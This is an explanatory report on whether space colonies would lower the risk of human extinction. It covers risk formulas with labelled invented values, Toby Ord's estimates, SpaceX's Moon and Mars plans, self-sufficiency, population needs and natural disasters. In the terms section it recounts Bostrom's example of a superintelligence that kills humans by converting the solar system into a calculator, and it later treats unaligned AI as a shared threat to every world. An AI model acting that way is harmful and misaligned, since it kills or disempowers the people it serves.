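# Space colonies as protection against human extinction, and why they may fail against a hostile superintelligence

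## What a colony must do to lower the risk of extinction

An off-world colony is a permanent human settlement beyond Earth, such as on the Moon, on Mars or in a space habitat. None exists yet. Crews have occupied the International Space Station continuously since 2000, but they depend on supplies from Earth and return home after some months. Scientists, writers and entrepreneurs have long argued that a colony would keep humanity alive if a disaster killed everyone on Earth. Under this "lifeboat strategy", the survivors could resettle Earth if conditions allowed.

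Whether a colony would protect humanity from extinction depends on the disaster. A volcanic eruption in Indonesia would not reach a town on Mars, but a war might, and so might a virus on a supply ship or a hostile superintelligence that can build its own rockets.

### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002) for the risk of outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent worldwide tyranny would therefore count, even if people survived under it. The lifeboat strategy mainly addresses extinction.

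A colony is self-sufficient if it can survive, repair itself and reproduce indefinitely with no supplies from Earth. A refuge is a place people have prepared so that some of them can survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. A colony, a bunker or a remote island could serve as a refuge.

A superintelligence is an artificial mind far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including science, engineering and strategy. It is hostile if its goals lead it to kill or disempower humans, with or without malice. In Bostrom's example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills them without malice by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

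### The history of the lifeboat argument

Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, traces the argument for space colonies as protection against extinction to 1844, when the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky imagined people moving their economy off the planet to stave off a collapse from overpopulation and exhausted resources. In the 1890s two other Russians, Nikolai Fedorov and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, concluded that humanity could survive in the long term only by leaving Earth. The atomic bomb gave the idea a military purpose. Planners wanted to disperse the population into the countryside to make cities less attractive targets, and *The Ecological Colonization of Space* (2011) describes people in space as the ultimate stage of that programme. Some accounts date the argument only to 1980, when Louis J. Halle wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that colonies in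 space would keep humanity safe in the event of a global nuclear war.

The physicist Stephen Hawking did much to popularise the argument. In 2001 he said that he did not expect humanity to survive another thousand years unless it spread into space, and the Mail & Guardian reported that an engineered virus worried him more than nuclear war. In 2006 he told the BBC that once people had independent colonies "our future should be safe", as quoted in Centauri Dreams's *Hawking* (2006). Around the same time, the journalist William Burrows and the biochemist Robert Shapiro were running the Alliance to Rescue Civilization, which wanted a "backup" of people, science and art on the Moon. The Lifeboat Foundation, which had its own colony plan, absorbed the Alliance in 2007. The best-known advocate today is Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, who restated his plan for a Mars colony in January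 2021, as Webb notes in *Worlds Beyond Ours*. Whole Earth Redux's *Should We Stay or Should We Go?* presents Musk and his rival Jeff Bezos as successors to Gerard O'Neill, the physicist who proposed large space colonies in the 1970s.

### Three conditions and a formula

Much of Hawking's claim hangs on the word "independent". A colony that needs spare parts from Earth dies some time after Earth does. A colony that the same disaster destroys is no help either, however well it feeds itself. And a colony could make matters worse, for example by giving people a new enemy or a new weapon. So a colony lowers the risk of extinction only if:

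- it can live without Earth;
- the disaster does not reach it;
- its existence does not add more danger than it removes.

One formula holds all three conditions:

**extinction risk = p × [1 − (1 − c) × s] + a**

The symbols stand for chances over some fixed period, such as a century:

- **p** is the chance of a disaster that kills everyone on Earth.
- **c** is the chance that this disaster also destroys the colony.
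- **s** is the chance that the colony, if the disaster spares it, survives alone.
- **a** is the risk of extinction that the colony itself adds.

The colony escapes the disaster with chance (1 − c) and then survives alone with chance s, so (1 − c) × s is the chance that the lifeboat works. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that it fails. Humanity dies out if Earth is lost and the lifeboat fails, or if the colony brings about a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. (Adding a at the end slightly double-counts cases in which both happen. For small values the error is negligible.)

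Without a colony, the risk is p. The colony therefore lowers the risk only when a is smaller than p × (1 − c) × s.

As an example with invented values, suppose that p is 10 percent, c is 30 percent, s is 50 percent and a is 1 percent. The colony works as a lifeboat with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and fails with probability 0.65. The risk of extinction is then 0.10 × 0.65 + 0.01 = 0.075, or 7.5 percent, compared with 10 percent without a colony. The table shows the risk when one value is changed at a time.

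| Case (all values invented) | p | c | s | a | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No colony | 10% | – | – | – | 10% |
| Colony as in the example | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1% | 7.5% |
| Colony that cannot live without Earth | 10% | 30% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Disaster that nearly always reaches the colony | 10% | 95% | 50% | 1% | 10.75% |
| Colony that adds more danger | 10% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 11.5% |

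In each of the last three rows, humanity would be safer without the colony. The formula multiplies (1 − c) by s, so if either is zero, a high value of the other doesn't help. For example, a fully self-sufficient colony gives no protection against a disaster that always reaches it.

A single value of c is also misleading, because an asteroid and a hostile superintelligence have very different chances of reaching Mars. It is more accurate to calculate the first part of the formula separately for each kind of disaster and add up the results.

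The value of s is a matter of degree and changes over time. *Security Among The Stars*, the summary of a 2022 research essay on settlement and existential risk, warns that a settlement which cannot sustain itself may succumb to a catastrophe that never affects it directly. A commenter on the essay replies that a backup does not need to be fully self-sufficient. If a pandemic killed everyone on Earth, a colony could repopulate the planet as long as it could outlast the disease and make a couple of trips back. The commenter thinks a colony might offer this partial protection by 2050 to 2060. Hawking said in 2016 that self-sustaining colonies were at least a hundred years away, according to The Independent's *Humanity is going to use science and technology to wipe itself out*. A colony protects nobody until s is well above zero, but any danger it adds begins immediately.

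The value of a is the most disputed of the four. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues against expansion into space in his book *Dark Skies*, and Roy (2020), in a review also titled *Dark Skies*, summarises its thesis as the claim that expansion will lower the probability of human survival. In terms of the formula, Deudney holds that a is larger than anything the lifeboat could save. A critic in The Space Review objects that Deudney lists six threats from settlement without comparing a future with settlements to one without. The critic is right about the method, since a large a is only half of the comparison. But the critic also argues that a spacefaring civilisation could survive a longer list of threats, which does not show that the total risk is lower until somebody has counted the new threats as well.

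The value of *a* could even be negative if settlement reduces the risk on Earth itself. *Security Among The Stars* expects settlement to produce technologies that help with climate change and the design of disaster shelters, and to change how people think about their common future. These benefits are much harder to estimate than whether a colony can grow its own food.

### Many settlements

The case for settlement looks strongest when there are many worlds. Suppose humanity lives on n self-sufficient worlds, and each has a chance q of dying out in a given century, independently of the others. The chance that they all die out in the same century is qⁿ. With five worlds and a 10% chance for each, this is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

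Now add a single cause that destroys every world at once, with a chance k per century. The chance of extinction becomes:

**k + (1 − k) × qⁿ**

With k = 0.05 and the same five worlds, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001, or just over 5 percent. That is about 5,000 times the figure for independent worlds. Adding more worlds barely helps, because the result cannot fall below k.

| Number of worlds (q = 0.1) | Extinction risk, no shared cause | Extinction risk, shared cause k = 0.05 |
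|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.095% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.001% |

Settling a second world provides nearly all the protection against extinction that settlement can provide. After that, the only way to make humanity much safer is to reduce k, which settling more worlds does not do.

The gap becomes very large over long periods. Suppose q is the same as before, and people add one world each century and resettle any they lose. If the worlds fail independently, the chance of losing all of them is 10 percent in the first century, 1 percent in the second, 0.1 percent in the third and so on. These chances shrink so fast that humanity has about an 89 percent chance of never dying out. If a shared cause has a 5 percent chance of destroying every world each century, humanity's chance of surviving is at most 36 percent over twenty centuries and below 1 percent over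 a hundred.

The floor may also rise as people spread, because some disasters could start on any world and then destroy all of them. If each world has a 1 percent chance per century of starting one, five worlds have a combined chance of about 5 percent, and fifty worlds about 40 percent. These figures are again invented, but they show how a can grow with the number of settlements.

### Which disasters worlds would share

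The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point about independence in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. He accepts that a growing number of settlements could let humanity survive indefinitely if their risks were independent. But he argues that many risks are correlated, meaning that if they destroy one settlement, they are more likely to destroy the others too.

Ord distinguishes risks by how strongly they are correlated between worlds. Disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are partly correlated, meaning a world is somewhat more likely to suffer them if another world already has. Unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, is almost completely correlated. So is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads outward, destroying everything it reaches. Ord concludes that settlement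 would help by removing the uncorrelated risks but would be far from sufficient.

A colony still has some value if its risks are partly correlated with Earth's. If a war that ended life on Earth had a 60 percent chance of destroying the colony too (c = 0.6), the colony would have a 40 percent chance of surviving. The protection disappears only as c approaches 1.

How much this matters depends on which disasters are likely. In his book, Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. The last column lists his estimates alongside his distinction. Natural disasters are mostly independent, since an asteroid or an eruption affects only one planet.

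| Cause | Ord's 2020 estimate, next 100 years | Would other worlds share it? |
|---|---|---|
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | Mostly not |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Partly |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Partly |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Almost completely |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 | – |

The figure for natural risks has the firmest basis, because humans have survived those risks for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord explains that the natural risk could not really be 1 percent per century, because people would have been very unlikely to survive that long. The chance would be about 2 in a billion. No comparable record exists for engineered pandemics or AI, and those figures are one author's judgements.

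Ord asks readers to treat his risk estimates as orders of magnitude, any of which could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even that margin surprisingly narrow for this subject. It also notes that Ord never defines exactly what "unaligned AI" includes. He focuses on a system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions a slow slide into an AI-controlled world and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. A colony's prospects would differ in each case. *Critical Review of The Precipice* disputes his figures for engineered pandemics and AI, the two largest in the table. It argues that accuracy matters because the book's central thesis is that humanity is in a short period of uniquely high risk.

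Ord's estimates also include the permanent collapse of civilisation and inescapable dystopia, as well as extinction, so they cannot simply replace p in the formula. The difference is large for nuclear war. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord recalled that when he wrote *The Precipice*, scientists knew of no way an all-out war with existing arsenals would lead to human extinction.

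In the same talk, Ord declined to give new numbers, saying that none of the old ones had "moved that far". He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia due to expire. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear overall direction.

Even large errors in the estimates are unlikely to change the order of the table. Ord's estimate for AI is a thousand times his estimate for all natural risks combined. If the AI estimate were three times too high and the natural estimate three times too low, the risk from AI would still be more than a hundred times larger. If his figures are right, a colony that protected humanity perfectly against every natural disaster, but against nothing else, would remove less than a thousandth of the total risk this century. Engineered pandemics make up about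 a fifth of that total. Unaligned AI makes up about three-fifths, and Ord expects other worlds to share that risk almost completely.

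## A city on Mars and the problem of self-sufficiency

SpaceX has the best-known plan for an off-world colony. *Mars & Beyond*, a page on the company's website, says a self-sufficient Martian city would need "upwards of one million people" and millions of tonnes of cargo. Several thousand Starships, the large reusable rockets that SpaceX is developing, would carry them. More than ten ships would leave each day during the launch windows that open about every 26 months, when Earth and Mars line up.

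Musk has often said that the city has to be so large so that it can carry on if supply ships from Earth stop coming for any reason. In the formula above, s is the chance that a colony survives alone in this way.

### The size of the plan

In 2019 Musk estimated that a self-sustaining city would need about one million tons of cargo. Inverse calculated that delivering it would cost around $100 billion at $100,000 per ton. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's Falcon 9 rocket brought the cost of reaching Earth orbit down to about $2,700 per kilogram, or $2.7 million per tonne. For the $100 billion estimate to hold, delivery to Mars would have to cost about one twenty-seventh of that. The estimate also excludes the cost of the cargo itself.

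The current version of Starship is designed to lift 100 tonnes to orbit. One million tonnes of cargo would fill 10,000 ships, and one million people would fill another 10,000 if each ship carried 100. About nine launch windows open in twenty years, so more than 2,000 ships would have to leave in each one, not counting the tankers that refuel them in orbit. The cargo alone would weigh about 135 times as much as the roughly 7,400 tonnes that SpaceX had launched to orbit by the end of March 2026.

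### The Moon now comes first

In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city on the Moon", in a post reproduced in Gamereactor's *Everything you need to know about Musk's plan*. He thought the company could build it in less than ten years, whereas a Mars city would take more than 20. Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days, so engineers can test and correct their designs much faster than for Mars. Work on Mars would begin in about five to seven years.

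SpaceX's target dates for Mars have slipped repeatedly. Musk first proposed an uncrewed landing by 2018, and then one in 2022 (Kelvey, *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan*). A later plan had cargo leaving as early as 2026 and people landing in the early 2030s (FOX 29, *Elon Musk unveils SpaceX's latest plans for colonizing Mars*). By June 2026, the earliest date for uncrewed cargo was 2028 (Fortune, 2026).

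The prospectus, filed that same month, still gives extinction as a reason for expanding beyond Earth. SpaceX writes that living on one planet exposes humanity to uncontrollable threats, and that expansion will "ensure species-level redundancy". The prospectus describes a lunar presence as a stepping stone to a civilisation on Mars, but sets no date for a Mars colony, on the grounds that it needs new and unproven technologies. City AM criticised the filing in an article titled *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*.

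Musk has a financial reason to pursue a Mars colony. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) reports that the board granted him a billion shares. To receive all of them, he must bring the company to a market value of $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent colony of at least one million people on Mars. The colony could meet that population target while still importing its medicines and computer chips.

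Musk's more recent statements concern the Moon. In July 2026 he said he hoped to take up to "tens of thousands" of people to a lunar base within ten years. He admitted that the figure was rather outrageous, since only a dozen or so people have ever been to the Moon (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). In August he told investors about plans to build satellite factories there (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*).

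Starship is still a test vehicle. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released a batch of satellites, but SpaceX cut the flight short for safety (Associated Press, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*, 2026). In October, Jones noted that the rocket had yet to demonstrate major capabilities needed for complete missions to the Moon or Mars (*SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, 2026). On the next flight, on 13 November, the booster exploded on splashdown while the ship continued in orbit (Barker, *SpaceX Starship on track to land at Texas base*, 2026).

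Putting the Moon first would both help and hurt the lifeboat strategy. Engineers would learn sooner how to keep people alive off Earth. But the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb explains in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019) that living without Earth's support would be harder on the Moon than on Mars. Mars has a day of just over 24 hours, a thin atmosphere and abundant water, while the Moon has a day about four weeks long and virtually no air. The two-day supply route from Earth to the Moon also weakens the incentive to make anything locally that a factory on Earth can make more cheaply.

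### Why a base is not yet a refuge

A base on Mars could grow its own food and recycle its water, yet still fail within a few years of losing contact with Earth. Pumps wear out, filters clog, and medicines expire. The residents would need to be able to make replacements, as well as the machines that produce them.

Four kinds of goods are especially difficult:

- **Spare parts.** A workshop can print a bracket from metal powder, but it also needs the powder, the lasers in the printer, and seals and bearings from quite different industries.
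- **Medicines.** Antibiotics, insulin and anaesthetics need pure chemicals or living cell cultures, as well as equipment to test each batch.
- **Electronics.** Computers control the air supply in a modern habitat. The plants that make advanced chips are among the most complex factories on Earth and depend on thousands of suppliers.
- **Energy equipment.** Solar panels and batteries degrade, and reactors need fuel. A colony that cannot replace them loses its heat, light and air.

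A Mars colony would need more spare parts from Earth as it grew. In 2014 Sydney Do and colleagues at MIT examined the plans of Mars One, a Dutch venture that wanted to settle Mars four people at a time. They calculated that after 130 months spare parts would make up 62 percent of the mass delivered to the surface, because each new crew would bring more machines to maintain.

Large stores would help for a while. The time a colony can last on them is:

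**years of supply = stock of imported goods ÷ (yearly use of goods × share imported)**

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 settlers each use one tonne of manufactured goods a year and keep 5,000 tonnes of imports in store. If they import a tenth of what they use, the stores last five years after shipments stop, and if they import a hundredth, 50 years. Only a colony that imports nothing has no such limit. In practice the danger comes sooner, because some supplies run out before others. A colony with enough copper wire for 50 years would still be in danger after two if it had only two years' supply of water-pump seals.

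Stored supplies could still be enough for settlers who only have to outlast a disaster and then return to Earth. To return, they would need working ships, fuel, and someone who can land without help from the ground.

### How many people a colony needs

Published estimates of the smallest viable colony range from about a hundred people to many millions, mostly because they measure different things.

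**Genetic viability** depends on having enough founders to avoid harmful inbreeding. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi (2018) simulated a starship crew on a 6,300-year voyage and found that 98 people were enough, given strict rules about who could have children with whom. The anthropologist Cameron Smith (2014) used population genetics to estimate that a voyage of about five generations would need 14,000 to 44,000 people. He allowed for the loss of genetic diversity in a small founding group and for at least one severe catastrophe on the way, and he did not assume that a computer would choose the settlers' partners. His assumptions seem safer for a refuge, though frozen sperm and embryos might reduce the number of living founders needed.

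**Labour for bare survival** sets a minimum population, since there must be enough people to do all the necessary work in the hours they have. In a 2020 paper, Jean-Marc Salotti, an engineer in Bordeaux, estimated this minimum at 110. He compared the working time settlers have with the time survival takes, including work on food and air, energy, industry, construction, and social tasks such as raising children. Many jobs serve several people at once, so the work per person falls as the group grows. Salotti called the size of this effect the sharing factor.

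A simplified version of Salotti's calculation, with values invented to reproduce his result of 110 people, shows how the minimum population depends on the assumptions. Suppose the shared jobs take 2,200 hours a week however many settlers there are, and each settler can work 50 hours a week but needs 30 of them for his or her own upkeep. That leaves 20 hours per person for the shared jobs, so the colony needs 2,200 ÷ 20 = 110 people. If upkeep takes 40 hours, the colony needs 220 people, and at 45 hours it needs 440.

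Salotti's figure also assumes that the settlers arrive with suitable equipment, cooperate well and live simply, using a small range of products they can make from local materials. It is best read as a minimum under good conditions. With 110 people, a colony might have one surgeon and one expert on the air system, and a single accident could kill both.

**An industrial economy** is one that can reproduce its own technology, including electronics and medicines. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people this takes. Musk's figure of a million is the most famous, but *Mars & Beyond* gives no calculation for it. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining present-day technology takes at least 100 million people, because so many specialised trades depend on one another. Automation could lower the number considerably. Simpler technology could too, but settlers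 on Mars can give up much less than people on Earth because they need machines to breathe.

The last threshold matters most for the lifeboat strategy. For 110 settlers who depend on imported chips, s falls close to zero once their stores run out, regardless of their genetic diversity or working hours.

### Food, air and water

Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt, planetary scientists at the University of Central Florida, studied one part of the problem, food, in *Feeding One Million People on Mars* (2019). They modelled a settlement that grows to a million people through immigration and births, and compared the calories it would need with those it could produce. Grazing animals would take too much room, so the settlers would eat plants, insects, and meat and fish grown from cells. Much of the farming would be in tunnels under artificial light. They concluded that the settlement could feed itself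 within about 100 years, but would have to import large amounts of food until then.

A century is already a long time to wait for a refuge, and the estimate covers only food. Tunnel farms also need lamps, pumps and power, so a settlement that grows all its own food could still starve if its lamps failed.

In the longest large test of a sealed habitat, eight people shut themselves inside Biosphere 2 in September 1991. It was a glass complex of about 1.3 hectares in Arizona with its own farm, small rainforest and miniature ocean. Over the next 16 months the oxygen in the air fell from 20.9 percent to about 14.5 percent, roughly equivalent to the air at an altitude of 4,000 metres. The crew became exhausted, and in January 1993 the managers pumped in oxygen from outside. Jeffrey Severinghaus and colleagues worked out only afterwards that microbes in the rich soil had been using up oxygen faster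 than the plants replaced it. The microbes also gave off carbon dioxide, which should have revealed the problem, but the bare concrete absorbed much of it.

Settlers on Mars would have an advantage over the Biosphere 2 crew in Arizona, because their habitat need not be closed. They could extract oxygen from the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or from ice. An instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover used the first method to make 122 grams of oxygen between 2021 and 2023. A slow loss of oxygen therefore need not kill a colony, but the settlers would be replacing a natural cycle with a machine that needs parts. Biosphere 2 also shows that a fault can come from something nobody is monitoring, in that case the walls.

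The International Space Station already relies on machines. NASA reported in 2023 that the station's equipment could recover 98 percent of the water the crew uses. But reaching that level took decades of repairs with parts from Earth, and nearly all of the crew's food still arrives by cargo ship.

### Gravity, radiation and children

A lasting colony has to raise children, and researchers know almost nothing about how human bodies develop in Martian gravity, which is 38 percent of Earth's. Astronauts in weightlessness lose bone and muscle despite hours of exercise, and no one knows whether Martian gravity is strong enough to prevent this. The only people who have lived in partial gravity are the Apollo astronauts on the Moon, and none stayed much longer than three days.

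NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 0.67 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a day on the surface of Mars. That is about 245 millisieverts a year, roughly 100 times the average natural dose on Earth. Somebody living without shielding would pass NASA's career limit for astronauts, 600 millisieverts, in about two and a half years. A few metres of soil over the roof would stop most of the radiation, so the difficulty is mainly in building the shelters and having to live inside them. The effect on pregnancy and small children remains uncertain.

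The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith make the sceptical case in *A City on Mars* (2023). They started out as enthusiasts for space settlement and changed their minds during the research. They argue that scientists know far too little about reproduction in space and about closed ecosystems to plan a city responsibly. They also reject Mars as a backup for the near future, because Earth after a nuclear war or severe climate change would still be much easier to live on. They recommend decades of research, then a large settlement all at once.

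Gottlieb, who defends settlement, had replied to the point about children four years before the book came out. He agrees that nobody knows whether people can reliably reproduce in low gravity. If they can't, he suggests "reproduction centers" in orbit around Mars, which would rotate to imitate Earth's gravity. Anyone able to build a city on Mars could presumably build these too. He adds that a colony can succeed without being pleasant, as long as it keeps humanity going.

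The reply rebuts the claim that low gravity makes a colony impossible, but it is weaker for a colony that has lost contact with Earth, because the settlers would have to maintain a space station, and rockets to reach it, for as long as they wanted children. If growing bodies also need normal gravity, the children might have to live in orbit for years.

Other advocates would rather learn by building. A favourable account of Musk's plans in Quillette (2025) predicts more failed test flights before Starship works but still describes a clear path to a first city. This approach has worked well for rockets, because an exploded booster costs money and the next one can fly a few months later. But a study of whether children grow up healthy on Mars would take about 20 years, and the children could not consent to it.

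### When the protection would begin

Suppose the risk of extinction is the same in every year of the next century, and the colony becomes independent in year T. It can then help against only part of the century's risk:

**share of the risk covered = (100 − T) / 100**

The table applies this to several estimates, counting from 2026.

| Estimate | Independence in year T | Share of the century's risk covered |
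|---|---|---|
| Musk in 2026: a Mars city takes more than 20 years | over 20 | under 80% |
| Musk in 2016: a million people, early date (2056) | 30 | 70% |
| Musk in 2016: a million people, late date (2116) | 90 | 10% |
| Hawking in 2016: at least 100 years | 90 or later | 10% or less |
| Cannon and Britt: 100 years to grow enough food, starting in 2033 | 107 | 0% |

Musk's 2016 figures come from The Planetary Society's *A million people in 40 to 100 years* (2016). His dates are for building a city or reaching a given population, so the first three rows are based on the assumption that the city becomes independent at the same time. The last row starts from the latest year in Musk's range for beginning work on Mars.

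These shares are upper limits, because the colony must also escape the disaster and survive alone. With T = 50 and the earlier example values (c = 30 percent and s = 50 percent), the colony removes 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 17.5 percent of the risk. If p is 10 percent for the century, the colony lowers it by 1.75 percentage points, and any danger the colony adds has to be smaller than that.

The risk may not be spread evenly over time either. If half of it falls in the first 25 years and the rest is spread evenly over the next 75, a colony that becomes independent in year 50 protects against only a third of the total. Following the Weinersmiths' advice to wait would delay independence further, although a colony that starts early and fails never becomes independent.

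A colony's protective value also depends on how long the danger lasts. If the risk stays constant for 1,000 years, a colony that takes a century to become independent covers 90 percent of that period. People who care about the very long term can therefore accept a colony that becomes independent late, provided that humanity survives the first century by other means. But if the dangerous period is short, as Ord believes, most of the danger will have passed by the time the colony is ready.

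### Whether extinction risk justifies settling Mars

The philosopher Ian Stoner argues that people ought not to build a colony on Mars, whether or not it would work. His paper *Humans Should Not Colonize Mars* (2017) rests on a "principle of scientific conservation". Roughly, researchers may damage an object of scientific interest only if this does not threaten what is valuable about it and they have no adequate alternative. A city would contaminate Mars and destroy evidence that scientists could never recover. Stoner accepts that a weightier reason could override the principle, but he finds none.

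Gottlieb grants the principle and argues that human survival is such a reason. He asks readers to imagine a newly discovered pyramid containing a vial of elixir that offers the best chance of curing cancer. Getting the vial out means destroying the pyramid. He thinks that most people would take the vial, and that saving humanity matters even more than curing cancer.

Stoner has two objections to justifying a Mars colony as a way to survive extinction. The first is that a colony protects against few threats. It would not help against a nearby supernova, and settlers would bring war and environmental destruction with them. Gottlieb answers that a nuclear war on Earth need not spread to Mars. Stoner's second objection is that cheaper measures, such as asteroid detection and seed banks, would be enough. Stoner finds it hard even to imagine an asteroid impact that kills every human. Gottlieb replies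 that each of these measures covers a narrow range of threats, while distance protects a colony against several, including pandemics, and that Mars could also serve as a way station to somewhere better.

A more serious difficulty, which Gottlieb raises himself, is that the colony will probably fail. He changes the story so that the attempt to recover the elixir will probably destroy the pyramid for nothing, and he believes most people would still try. This seems right for a pyramid, since a failed attempt would waste money and destroy a monument but give nobody cancer. But a failed colony could leave humanity in more danger, if Deudney is right about the risks of expansion. The story has no counterpart to a, and the colony's low odds of success are acceptable only if a is small.

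Gottlieb's conclusion is modest. He assumes for most of the paper that settling Mars would give humanity the best chance of long-term survival. He says that to show people have a duty to do it, one would need to compare its costs and benefits with those of other projects, such as reducing nuclear arsenals. He does argue against waiting for a visible threat, since "you do not buy health insurance only when death is at your door". That is a good reason to start early on a project that takes a century, but it doesn't settle which project to choose.

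### Who would pay for a century

Gottlieb argues in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (2022) that democracies will struggle to fund a self-sufficient colony because voters give little weight to people who live long after them. Economists express this as a discount rate. At 5 percent a year, a benefit t years from now is worth 1/1.05ᵗ of the same benefit today. A death in 75 years then counts for 2.58 percent as much as a death now, and someone's well-being in 100 years counts for 0.76 percent as much as the same well-being today.

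Surveys suggest that many people value future lives less than present ones. In a telephone survey that Gottlieb cites, respondents would give up 45 lives 100 years from now to save one life today, which implies an annual discount rate of about 3.9 percent. Another study found ratios of up to 243 to 1, which implies a rate of about 5.6 percent. Gottlieb notes that researchers dispute such figures. He thinks it is morally indefensible to value people less merely because they live later, but his argument requires only that voters do so.

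Extinction does not seem to change this much. Gottlieb describes a study in which Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people in the United States and Britain to compare three futures: no catastrophe, one that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. But of those who did, only about 23.5 percent thought that going from 99 to 100 percent, the loss a space colony is meant to prevent, was worse than going from no catastrophe to 99 percent.

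Discounting reduces the value of a colony more than that of most safety measures, because a colony costs the most at the beginning and protects nobody until much later. At a rate of 5 percent, protection that starts in 50 years and continues indefinitely is worth 8.7 percent of the same protection starting today. A better asteroid survey, by contrast, can begin to help within a few years. Each generation also has a reason to leave the expense to the next, which Gottlieb calls buck-passing. Even if one government starts a colony, a later one can cancel it, as Richard Nixon did with the Apollo programme.

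SpaceX may be able to fund a colony without relying on voters, but the project would depend on Musk. According to SpaceX, its satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, and the company spent $3 billion on developing Starship. In its prospectus, SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82 percent of the votes after the share sale, so impatient shareholders could not easily stop him. But the company put more than three times as much capital into AI in 2025 as into its space business. Musk was 54 when SpaceX filed the prospectus and would be 104 if the colony became independent in 50 years, so his successors and the company's customers and investors would have to keep paying for it.

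Gottlieb limits his argument to states whose citizens have some control over legislation, but avoiding that control has drawbacks too. He warns that, without institutional reform, the conditions that make a colony most likely may also be those in which its people are most likely to suffer. Settlers who depend on their rulers for air would find it hard to object to mistreatment.

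## Asteroids, eruptions and other natural disasters

The chance c that an asteroid impact or volcanic eruption on Earth also destroys a colony on Mars is close to zero. The open questions are how often natural disasters occur that could kill everyone on Earth, and whether some people there would survive one.

### A Chicxulub-sized impact

About 66 million years ago, an asteroid 10 to 15 km wide hit what is now the Yucatán Peninsula in Mexico and left the Chicxulub crater, about 200 km across. The impact probably wiped out around 75 percent of all species, according to *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*.

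If an asteroid of that size struck today, the blast, earthquakes and tsunamis would kill people across a large region within hours. Rock thrown above the atmosphere would fall back around the globe and heat the air, though researchers disagree about whether the heat would start fires worldwide. People underground or far from the impact could survive this stage.

Most of the deaths would come later, from hunger. Soot, dust and sulfur droplets high in the atmosphere would dim the Sun, and harvests would fail on every continent. Scientists still dispute which material did the most harm 66 million years ago. The sulfur study estimates that the impact released 67 billion tonnes of sulfur, give or take 39 billion. This is about a fifth of what earlier models suggested and implies a milder winter. Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (2016), in *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*,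 blame soot from the oil-rich rock at the impact site. If they are right, the location mattered as much as the size. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* estimates that only about 13 percent of the planet's surface held enough oil-rich rock for an impact to cause a mass extinction.

The cold could last for years. Julia Brugger and colleagues (2017) simulated the effect of 100 billion tonnes of sulfur. The average global temperature fell by at least 26°C, stayed below freezing for 3 to 16 years and took more than 30 years to recover. Even so, Earth would probably not freeze over completely. In *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth*, a simulated impact with a similar amount of sulfur covered the planet in ice during an ice age, but not in the climate of a few centuries ago.

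Smaller asteroids do less damage but can still cause famine. In *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions*, simulated asteroids about 500 to 750 metres wide cooled the planet by up to 4°C and cut plant growth on land by up to 36 percent. The disruption lasted more than four years.

*Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a disaster has to kill virtually everyone in all the different environments where people live. If one person in 100,000 survived, there would still be about 80,000 people, almost twice Smith's upper figure for a starship crew, although they might live in groups too scattered to find each other. A four-month supply of food for the whole world would feed 1 percent of the population for 33 years, if it did not spoil and the survivors could reach it. They could also fish, and burn coal and wood for heat. The ancestors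 of today's mammals, birds and crocodiles survived the Chicxulub winter with none of these advantages, though nobody can be sure that humans would survive a similar disaster.

### A supervolcanic eruption

A supervolcano can eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Hot gas and ash kill people nearby, and ash ruins crops and water supplies over a much wider area. The global danger comes from sulfur dioxide, which forms a bright haze in the upper atmosphere and reflects sunlight for several years. As with an asteroid, most victims would starve. But the Chicxulub impact released far more sulfur than any known eruption, at least a hundred times as much if the snowball study is right.

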